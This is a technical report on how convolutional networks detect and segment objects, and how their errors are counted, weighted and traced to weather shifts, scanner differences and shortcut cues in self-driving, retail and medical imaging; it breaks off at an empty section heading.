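# Safety and reliability of convolutional networks in self-driving perception, retail object detection and medical image segmentation

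## How convolutional networks detect and outline objects

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that analyses images by passing them through layers of small filters, whose settings it learns from examples. Researchers used such networks to read handwritten characters around 1990. They became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when one won the ImageNet photo classification contest by a wide margin. A detector is a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a scan, with the object or region it belongs to.

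Self-driving and driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and signs. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake, and if it detects one who is not there, the car may brake hard in front of following traffic. Shops use detectors to recognise products on shelves and at tills, and to flag goods that a customer seems not to have scanned. A wrong flag can lead staff to accuse an honest customer of theft. Hospitals use segmentation to outline tumours and organs so doctors can measure them or aim radiation at them. An outline that is too small can leave part of a tumour untreated, and one in the wrong place can direct radiation into healthy tissue.

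### Filters and layers

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in greyscale or three values per pixel in colour. A convolution slides a smaller grid of numbers, called a filter or kernel, over the image. At each position, it multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. Take a 3×3 filter whose rows are each −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of even brightness, the sum is 0. Over a patch whose three columns have brightness 10, 10 and 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. This filter gives large values at vertical edges between dark and bright areas, and small values elsewhere. The sums form a grid called a feature map. One layer usually applies dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces its own map.

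A convolutional filter applies the same small set of weights at every location, so a filter that responds to a wheel on the left of the image also responds to one on the right. For a 3D scan, the filter is a small block that slides along height, width and depth. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the size of the resulting map. If a side of the image has i pixels, the filter is k pixels wide, p zeros are added at each end and the filter moves s pixels at a time, the map has ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 values along that side, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, i = 5, k = 3, p = 1 and s = 2 give 3 values. Bigger steps save computation but produce a coarser map, which makes small objects harder to detect.

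After the convolution, a layer typically sets negative values to zero. Many layers then pool the map, keeping only the largest value in each small window, which shrinks the map. The next layer's filters slide over these maps instead of the pixels. After two stacked 3×3 filters, each output value depends on a 5×5 patch of the original image, and pooling between layers makes that patch grow much faster.

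Developers train the filter weights on labelled images instead of writing them by hand. They run the images through the network, compute a number, the loss, that measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and use an optimisation method called gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this over the whole collection many times.

To find out what the filters learn to respond to, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs and traced strong responses in each layer back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to images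 that seemed to have little in common, but the tracing showed that it was responding to the grass in their backgrounds.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over test images to see which parts affected the classification. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct label fell sharply, and if a nearby ball was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". This showed that the network relied on the object itself. But it could also use the grass in the background as evidence, which can mislead it under distribution shift, when the images it processes in use differ from those it was trained on.

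### One image through a detector

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is a good example because its steps are easy to separate. A stack of convolutional layers first turns a 1000×600-pixel photograph into feature maps of roughly 60×40 positions. At each position, the network places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 candidates. A small network then gives each candidate a score for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, and four numbers that adjust its edges.

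Many candidate boxes cover the same object, so the next step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and moves on to the next remaining box. The usual measure of overlap is the overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10×10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. Ren and colleagues set the limit at an IoU of 0.7, which left about 2,000 boxes, and passed the best 300 to the second stage.

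That stage scores each remaining box for every class of object and for "background", and adjusts its edges again. The system then discards boxes that score below the confidence threshold, removes duplicates again within each class, and outputs the remaining boxes. One-stage detectors skip the first selection and score every candidate directly. RetinaNet, for example, scores 163,206 boxes for an image of 640×480 pixels.

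A detector can lose an object at any of these steps. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced each miss to the step that caused it, using COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. These networks were designed in 2015 and 2017, so their miss rates are a poor guide to those of current networks. In 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's, the detector had a box in the right place but lost the object because of how it scored the box, most often by rating it as background. In a smaller group of misses, the detector discarded a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score. Failure to adjust a box's edges properly caused at most 2.5% of misses.

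### One scan through a U-Net

Segmentation requires the network to classify every pixel, which the shrinking feature maps make difficult. They gather context from a wide area but lose the exact position of borders. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) solved this problem in *U-Net* with a U-shaped network.

On the way down (downsampling), each level applies two 3×3 convolutions and then pools, which halves the width and height of the maps. The next level doubles the number of maps. On the way up (upsampling), each level enlarges the maps and joins to them a copy of the maps that had the same resolution on the way down. These copies, passed through skip connections, restore the fine detail that pooling discarded. A last convolution turns the values at each point into one score per class, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2 for tumour, 1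 for healthy organ and 0 for background become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the point gets the label "tumour".

The original U-Net labelled pixels in two-dimensional microscope images. The survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a three-dimensional version of U-Net for scans, and a related network, V-Net, that labels a whole MRI volume of the prostate at once. Everything described above also applies to these networks, with blocks in place of squares and voxels in place of pixels.

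Medical researchers adopted the design partly because labelled scans are scarce. Ronneberger and colleagues trained on very small sets of images and created more by randomly stretching and bending the originals. With 35 partly labelled images of one kind of cell, their network reached an average IoU of 92%, compared with 83% for the next best method. With 20 images of another kind of cell, it reached 77.5%, compared with 46% for the next best.

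### Counting errors

Suppose a set of test images contains five pedestrians, and a detector returns six boxes. Their confidence scores are 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.80 (wrong), 0.60 (correct), 0.45 (wrong) and 0.40 (correct). No box fits the fifth pedestrian.

Benchmarks commonly count a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object that has not already been matched to another box. A box of exactly the right size can be off to one side by up to a third of its width and still pass.

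A miss is a real object that the system fails to find, and the miss rate is the share of real objects it misses. A false alarm is a detection where no such object exists. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, give an example from driving: developers often flip training images upside down to get more variety, and a car's detector trained that way may report people in the reflections on puddles. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. The confidence threshold decides which boxes count, and moving it trades one error for the other:

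| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 67% |

The detection rate is the share of real objects that the network finds, or one minus the miss rate. Most papers call it "recall" or "sensitivity". In this report, "recall" always means a product recall, since recalls of cars and medical devices come up often.

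Average precision, or AP, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is calculated by varying the threshold, plotting precision against detection rate, and taking the area under the curve (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). In the example, each pedestrian found adds a fifth to the detection rate, and precision after each of the four detections is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67. The fifth pedestrian is not found and adds zero, so the area is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 0.68, which papers often write as 68. The mean over all classes is mAP, and COCO's main score also averages over increasingly strict IoU requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95. A product in use runs at one threshold, so its users get the performance shown in one row of the table, not the average.

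Medical researchers usually measure segmentation with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their volumes. If a tumour fills 1,000 voxels, the network marks 800, and 720 of those are right, Dice is 2 × 720 / 1,800 = 0.80. The IoU of the same two regions is 720 / 1,080 = 0.67, so the same outline looks better when scored with Dice. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the conversion IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice) and notes that the two scores nearly always rank methods in the same order, so reporting both adds nothing. Dice is a poor guide for very small structures.

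### Where convolution is still in use

Since about 2020, transformers have competed with convolutional networks. A transformer divides the image into patches and computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch (a step called attention), so distant parts of the image can affect each other directly. *MM-UNet* (2025) states that convolution's local view makes long-range relations hard to capture, while attention requires a lot of computation.

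Transformers now score highest in object detection, even among networks fast enough for live video. RF-DETR, which Robinson and colleagues built on a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, was the first real-time detector to pass 60 AP on COCO. In their own timings on one type of chip, its medium version reached 54.7 AP at 4.4 milliseconds per image, while the medium version of YOLOv11, which belongs to the best-known family of convolutional detectors, reached 48.3 AP at 5.2 milliseconds. For a newer member of that family, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report 40.9 to 57.5 AP across five network sizes, at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds. Both teams work for the companies that publish these detectors, and Robinson and colleagues found that published speeds vary a good deal with how each team measures them, so a gap of two or three points is weak grounds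 for choosing between detectors.

Detectors still use convolution mainly because it is easy to run. Its operations are standard on phones, cameras and small embedded computers, and Jocher and colleagues list 19 export formats for their network. The overview *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) rates transformers as the most accurate detectors but less suitable for devices without a graphics processor. Jocher and colleagues also call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, a plausible claim that comes from its maker.

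Designers of convolutional and transformer detectors have borrowed from each other. DETR, the first well-known transformer detector, puts a transformer on top of convolutional layers. In *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025), one version reached 43.4% mAP on COCO and beat the older convolutional detectors in the comparison, but it scored 61% on large objects and only 21% on small ones, such as distant pedestrians. YOLO26, like DETR, drops the separate duplicate-removal step by default, which avoids misses caused by one box suppressing a better one. Users can switch back to a version that keeps the step and is usually slightly more accurate.

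Medical segmentation has changed less. According to *MM-UNet*, nnU-Net, which automatically configures a U-Net for each new set of scans, is widely adopted in the field's competitions. *Towards Reliable Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025), which presents a modified nnU-Net, states that convolutional networks "continue to dominate" the field. Its developers also tried transformers, which did worse. They attribute this to too little training data and their own brief exploration of such designs, so it is unclear whether convolutional networks would keep their lead with more scans.

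All these comparisons are of published networks. The system running in a particular car, till or hospital may be different, and reports written after an accident or complaint seldom identify it. A crash report may establish that a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, but not whether its detector was convolutional, a transformer or a mixture, or whether the detector found the pedestrian and a later component discarded the result. Field cases are therefore evidence about neural perception from cameras and scanners in general, and only sometimes about convolution itself. Claims about convolution have to rest mostly on laboratory studies, which usually name the network they tested.

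## Working out how many errors can be tolerated

Every detector makes errors, so whoever builds or buys one has to decide beforehand how many of each kind are acceptable. The first step is to write down the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, equipment, people and uses for which the system is to be declared fit. The second is to list who is harmed by a miss and who by a false alarm, because they are often different people. With a car, a miss harms the pedestrian, and a false alarm harms the people in the car and behind it. In a shop, a miss harms the owner, and a false alarm harms an innocent customer. The developer then sets a tolerable rate for each harm and uses how often the situation arises to work out what the network has to achieve.

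### From collisions to missed encounters

The figures in this example are invented. A car meets one pedestrian in its path every 1,000 miles, and its developer will accept at most one collision caused by a perception error per 100 million miles. Over that distance the car meets 100,000 such pedestrians, so it may miss at most one encounter in 100,000. An encounter is one complete meeting with an object and may span many video frames. If the same car moves to a city centre where a pedestrian is in its path every 100 miles, the limit tightens to one in a million. The developer therefore has to specify the operating conditions before working out the limit.

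The calculation assumes that every missed encounter ends in a collision, but some pedestrians step out of the way. If the developer could show that half of all missed encounters end harmlessly, the network could be allowed to miss twice as many, but that is hard to show.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) worked through a fuller version of this calculation in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states (fast or slow, at a junction or between junctions, with or without a hazard that requires braking), at rates taken from recordings of human driving. When the car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, it had about a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours. Reducing the chance of overlooking each hazard to 1 in 10,000 cut the accident risk by a factor of about ten. They cite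 a rate of one accident per 100,000 hours for average human drivers in Germany, which is about a 9% chance over the same period.

That comparison makes the car look safer than it is, because this part of the model assumes that the car always notices an overlooked hazard after a short delay and cannot crash before then. Popov and colleagues call both probabilities of overlooking a hazard "likely very optimistic" and warn that the rate at which hazards turn into accidents may be impossible to measure accurately.

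The relative results are more useful. A given chance of overlooking a hazard increased the risk of serious accidents most in fast driving between junctions, so improving perception would help most there. The model also separates perception from driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to what the car perceives. Even with perfect perception, the least reliable policy tested gave a 1.2% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours. A developer who starts from a collision target for the whole car therefore has to reserve part of it for failures outside perception.

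### From frames to encounters

Test results usually give the share of objects missed in single frames, but the chance of missing an object for a whole encounter also depends on how correlated the errors are between frames. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1% of frames, and each encounter lasts ten frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, far below the limit of one in 100,000. If the errors are fully correlated, the network misses 1% of pedestrians in every frame and the rest in none, so the chance is 1%, a thousand times the limit.

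A little correlation between errors is enough to violate the requirement. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 throughout the encounter, perhaps because of dark clothing at night, and misses the others independently in 0.9% of frames. It still misses about 1% of frames overall, but it misses one whole encounter in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit.

Real errors do persist, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever caused the first miss is usually still there. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. A detector using lidar (laser scanner) data missed a car for three time steps in a row, probably because the car was distant and black. The tracker, which is the software that links detections over time, then has to estimate the probability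 that the car is still there. Its estimate falls from 0.999 to 0.11 if it treats the misses as independent, with a 5% chance of each, but is 0.875 if it allows for persistent misses. Assuming independence can therefore lead the software to discard a real vehicle.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test how missed detections affect driving. They randomly removed the vehicle ahead from the data that reached the driving software, varying both the share of time it was missing and the average length of each gap. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the total share of time the vehicle was missing.

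A requirement can therefore limit the number of consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead. A single missed frame is harmless there, but the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and the paper calculates that five more, fourteen in total, lead to a crash.

The developer also has to define a miss before counting them. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists the choices, such as whether one missed frame in the middle of a track counts. Another is whether the time of a detection is when the sensor recorded the data or when the result reached the driving software. Using the sensor's time leaves the network's computing time out of the test.

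Detections that come too late should also count as misses. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) allows for a 0.4-second delay and braking at 6 m/s² when judging whether a simulated collision was preventable. With those values, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 20 metres to stop. If the network first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the encounter counts as a miss under the requirement, even if every later frame is correct.

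### Rare events and false alerts

The shop example also uses invented figures. A camera system watches 10,000 checkouts, and in 100 of them (1%) the customer leaves an item unscanned. The system detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It gives 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so its precision is 90/288, or 31%. More than two in three alerts concern a customer who scanned everything. Even the true alerts are not all thefts, because people sometimes forget to scan things.

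Precision is low, even though both error rates look good on their own, because checkouts with nothing wrong outnumber the others by 99 to 1. False alerts from a small share of them therefore outnumber true alerts from a large share of the rest. If a supplier tests the same system on a set in which half the checkouts include an unscanned item, the system will give 4,500 true alerts and 100 false ones per 10,000 checkouts, a precision of 98%. To interpret a quoted precision figure, a buyer needs to know how common unscanned items were in the test.

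Pedestrians in a car's path are rarer still. Suppose a car encounters one every 1,000 miles. At 30 mph, driving that far takes about 33 hours, in which a network running at ten frames a second processes 1.2 million frames. If it reports a non-existent pedestrian in one frame in 100,000, it will make 12 false reports for each real pedestrian in the path. A car that braked on every single-frame detection would brake far more often for false detections than for people.

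Developers reduce this problem by requiring several detections in a row. In the simulated car used in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), objects reached the planning software only after being detected in four consecutive frames. This delays the response to real objects and does little to prevent false alarms that persist across frames. Motro and Ghosh expect many false alarms to persist, because a stationary feature of the scene that resembles a vehicle from one angle will still resemble one in the next frame.

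### Choosing the confidence threshold

For the 10,000 checkouts, three settings of the confidence threshold might give these results (again invented):

| Threshold | Detection rate | Wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Middle | 70% | 0.4% | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The low setting finds 20 more unscanned items than the middle one and produces 158 more false alerts, about eight for each extra item. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after an alert. If the till asks the customer to check the basket, a shop might accept the extra alerts. If a guard stops the customer at the door, even the high setting causes ten wrongful stops per 10,000 checkouts. A shop that will tolerate only one needs a setting that flags about 0.01% of properly scanned checkouts, and has to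 accept the detection rate that setting gives.

If the harm of a false alarm (F) and the harm of a miss (M) can be measured on one scale, acting on a detection makes sense when the probability that it is real exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act when its confidence is above 1%. If wrongly stopping a shopper is four times as bad as losing an item, it should act only above 80%. The formula works only if the network's confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are right. Otherwise the developer has to find the threshold by counting errors on test data.

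For the car, the developer would look for thresholds that meet the limit of one missed encounter in 100,000 and check whether any of them also keeps needless braking within its limit. If none does, the remaining options are a better network, another sensor, or narrower operating conditions, such as lower speeds or daylight only.

A threshold taken from one detector does not carry over to another. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detectors at a threshold of 0.1 on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, produced less than a tenth as many false cars as the lidar-based AB3DMOT, but missed 19% more real ones. This comparison does not establish which detector is better because, as Kaul and colleagues point out, the detectors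 are calibrated differently, so the same threshold gives each a different balance between false detections and missed objects.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Ordinary detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul and colleagues instead measure each error by the braking it would require. For a stationary object at distance R, a car with speed v and reaction time t has to decelerate at v² / (2(R − vt)). At 10 m/s (22 mph) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car has to brake moderately, at 2.3 m/s², for a pedestrian standing 25 metres away, and make an emergency stop, at 7.1 m/s², for one standing 10 metres away.

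The score for a miss is the highest deceleration reached while the object remains undetected. The score for a false alarm is the average deceleration multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed the car would lose. One false detection about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and scored 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

On nuScenes and a second set of recordings, Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the level that Kaul and colleagues define as critical. The weighting also changed the ranking of two lidar detectors on nuScenes. AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and would have slowed the vehicle about 50% more in total. The method ignores lanes, a large flaw that the paper reports, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using it to pick out failures to examine,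 not to certify safety.

Other metrics add the severity of the possible injury. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2020) lowers the score according to the likely impact speed and whether the undetected person is in a vehicle. In one KITTI scene, a system found five of nine objects with no false alarms, for a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 56%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed. Across the KITTI recordings used in the paper, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than the one-stage detector YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

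Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply how imminent a collision is by how severe it would be, and give the worst missed object 16 times the weight of most others. They tested this on 159 simulated crash scenarios with 4,995 frames. The average detection rate was 95%, yet the object safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell as low as 0.02. In one scenario, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 while the system missed the car about to hit it. The errors came from a statistical model of a sensor, not from a real detector, so the experiment shows how the score behaves but not how often real networks fail this way.

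A box's position also matters. In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) give higher scores to boxes that fully cover the object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object. Two boxes with the same IoU can then score differently, because a box slightly too close makes the car stop early, while one too far away may make it stop late.

### Whether the weighted scores predict collisions

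None of these studies compared its scores with collisions on real roads. The best evidence comes from closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car acts on its detections and its actions change what happens next.

Liao and colleagues tested twelve camera-based detectors, with 100 runs each, in a simulated car that parked itself while a pedestrian crossed its route. Their combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). These results are a narrow basis for predictions about city traffic, because ten of the twelve detectors were retrained versions of one network and the car followed a single rule, to brake fully for anything within braking range.

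Schreier and colleagues found much less advantage in specialized metrics. They tested 16 lidar detectors on 36 simulated urban routes, and ordinary average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation to 0.955. Metrics based on how far detection errors shifted the planned route had lower correlations, from 0.65 to 0.77. Half of the 16 detectors were copies saved midway through training, and this spread in quality makes high correlations easier to get. All of these scores are therefore probably less useful for choosing between two good detectors.

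Researchers can also use a correlation from one simulator to support much larger claims. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sharing data from roadside sensors would cut collisions at a junction from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The calculation assumes that detection score and collisions have a linear relationship and a correlation of −0.8, a value chosen with the parking simulation in mind. The paper acknowledges that these are strong assumptions and calls for closed-loop tests and long-term field studies.

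In the same paper, training a driving network to give more weight to the near side of objects cut its collision rate on nuScenes from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its ordinary detection score fell by about one point. nuScenes consists of recordings, so a "collision" here means that the planned path would have crossed another road user's position, and no other driver could react to it.

Results on recordings can differ from results in closed loop, where the car's actions change the scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the two for eight planning methods. The open-loop collision-avoidance score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving quality, partly because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum. A combined score that also covered progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90. These scores measure planning, so they are only indirect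 evidence about detectors.

Preventable collisions are rare in closed-loop tests, even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* compared several ways of running a detector over 465 simulated drives each and counted between two and eight preventable collisions per method, too few to rank the methods with confidence. It therefore also counted how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. Even so, it describes the experiment as a measure of "braking behavior, not driving safety".

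## How these networks fail and how each failure shows

In practice, a system's misses cluster in certain kinds of input, which a single miss rate doesn't show. A detector can find most cars at night but miss most buses, and a network that performs well on X-rays from one hospital can do no better than guessing on those from another. Each cluster has a cause, and testers can look for signs of most causes.

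### Changes in weather, camera or scanner

Training fits a network's filters to the brightness, colours and textures of the training images. When a new image differs in these, the same object produces different numbers in the feature maps. The 3×3 edge filter from the first section gives 570 where brightness jumps from 10 to 200, but only 30 at the edge of a dark bus on a dark street, where brightness rises from 10 to 20. Later layers trained on large values may not respond to such a small one.

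In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime road images and tested them, with no further training, on about 3,100 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. At night, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by 50% to 63%, depending on the detector. It fell by 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The daytime and bad-weather images come from different collections, so they differ in more than weather, but the small loss in fog suggests that the other differences had little effect. Mahin and colleagues deliberately left night images out of the training set, so their figures don't show how well a detector trained for night driving would perform.

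Missed pedestrians are easy to overlook when watching a detector's output, because the boxes it does draw are still mostly correct. For YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors, the detection rate for pedestrians fell from 55% by day to 36% at night, while precision barely changed (75% and 74%). To notice the loss, a tester has to label the pedestrians in night images and count how many have no box.

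In a hospital, a new scanner can cause the same kind of shift. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 480 tissue regions on each of five slide scanners. They trained a convolutional segmentation network on images from two of the scanners and ran it on the images from all five. If the scanner made no difference, the outlines for each region would be identical and their Dice score would be 1. The score averaged 0.85 between pairs of scanners and was 0.76 for the worst pair. A hospital can run this check without expert labels by scanning the same slides on two scanners.

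Ryu and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly changing the style of training images, such as their colours, and penalising the network whenever its outline changed. Agreement rose to 0.90 on average and 0.85 for the worst pair, and accuracy on a separate labelled test set rose from 0.80 to 0.82. Accuracy fell if the penalty was too strong, because a network can also avoid the penalty by producing the same useless outline every time.

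Augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, helps with other scans too. In *M3DA* (2025), a comparison of 3D segmentation methods under eight kinds of shift, nnU-Net's standard augmentations added 10.3 Dice points on average, with larger gains for CT than for MRI. But the baseline was very low. A plain U-Net averaged 0.37 over all eight shifts, and scored only 0.23 when it was trained on CT scans with contrast dye and tested on scans without it. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025) reports that the best combination of augmentations raised the score for the outer zone of the prostate from 61.5 Dice points to 68.4, compared with no augmentation.

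*C2FXNet* (2026) sorts existing methods for detecting objects in bad weather into three groups, each with a drawback. Cleaning up the image before detection takes a lot of computation. A single network trained to both remove haze and detect objects is complicated to design and tune. Adapting a network with unlabelled images from the new conditions can distort colours and make detections inconsistent.

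Transformers are not clearly more robust than convolutional networks to bad weather and darkness. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) took road segmentation networks trained on European streets in good daytime weather and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The error (100 minus the mean IoU) roughly tripled for older convolutional networks and doubled for recent networks. The recent group included transformers but also ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modernised design, so attention alone does not explain the improvement. Mahin and colleagues found that DETR, the only transformer they tested, lost the most accuracy at night. But it scored 0.28 mAP in clear weather, against 0.56 to 0.68 for the others, and had probably been trained badly.

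Large-scale pretraining does not remove the effect either. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) examined five large pretrained networks for tissue images. When plotted, the representations from four of them clustered by scanner instead of by specimen. The fifth network, UNI, did not show this clustering, but measurements showed that it was also sensitive to the scanner. An added training step reduced the sensitivity of all five and improved prediction of a tumour mutation.

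### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that appears with the target in the training images but is not part of it. One example is the grass that Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map responding to. Training can lower the loss with any cue that helps predict the label, so the network will use a shortcut if it is easier to learn than the target.

In a well-known early case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1% did. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random image with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images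 from Indiana. Ranking the images from the two hospitals only by source, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861. The network could easily have used the source in a similar way, since another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In one set, the pneumonia rate was about ten times higher at one hospital than at the other. The network trained on it did better on new images from those two hospitals than a network trained on balanced data, but it did no better on images from Indiana. Testers can also find signs of this problem without outside data. The original network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and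 0.733 on NIH's. A pooled score far above the score at every site suggests that the network is telling the sites apart.

In 2020, many developers trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays whose positive and negative cases came from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network and found that it lost half its predictive performance at new hospitals. They then swapped the letters that mark the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the letters, and they moved more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Simpler networks had the same weakness.

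DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. A network can infer a patient's sex, or how the patient was positioned, from X-rays taken at almost any hospital, and either may be linked to the disease at several of them. Good results in external validation (testing on data from places that supplied no training data) therefore do not rule out shortcuts. Researchers can test for a shortcut directly by swapping or erasing the suspected cue.

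Later work found shortcuts in newer networks and in segmentation. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six networks trained on X-rays and written reports. All six did better on images that showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues tested one of the six, MedCLIP, and found confidence patterns in its later layers that were consistent with reliance on drains.

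Segmentation networks can miss parts of an organ when a cue they learned to rely on is absent, though they seem less exposed to this failure because they have to trace an actual border. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*. They trained a network on pregnancy ultrasound images to which clinicians had added text and measuring marks. When they erased these from the test images, the Dice score fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for the fetal head and from 0.94 to 0.92 for the thigh bone. Traces left by the erasing may account for part of the loss.

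Most remedies depend on knowing or suspecting the cue. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, 2020) studied networks that diagnosed heart failure after training on a set skewed towards older patients. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66, and a simple form of transfer learning, which reuses a network trained for another task, raised it to 0.84. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports better results at outside hospitals when the training labels were more detailed. Adapting a network to a new hospital is a poor remedy. Lin and colleagues point out that a network that relied on a shortcut may have learned nothing about the disease that could be transferred.

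A developer can also search the data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to one kind of cue. If a detective can separate the sick from the healthy, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither cue in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method finds only cues for which someone has built a detective.

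### Weak groups behind a good average

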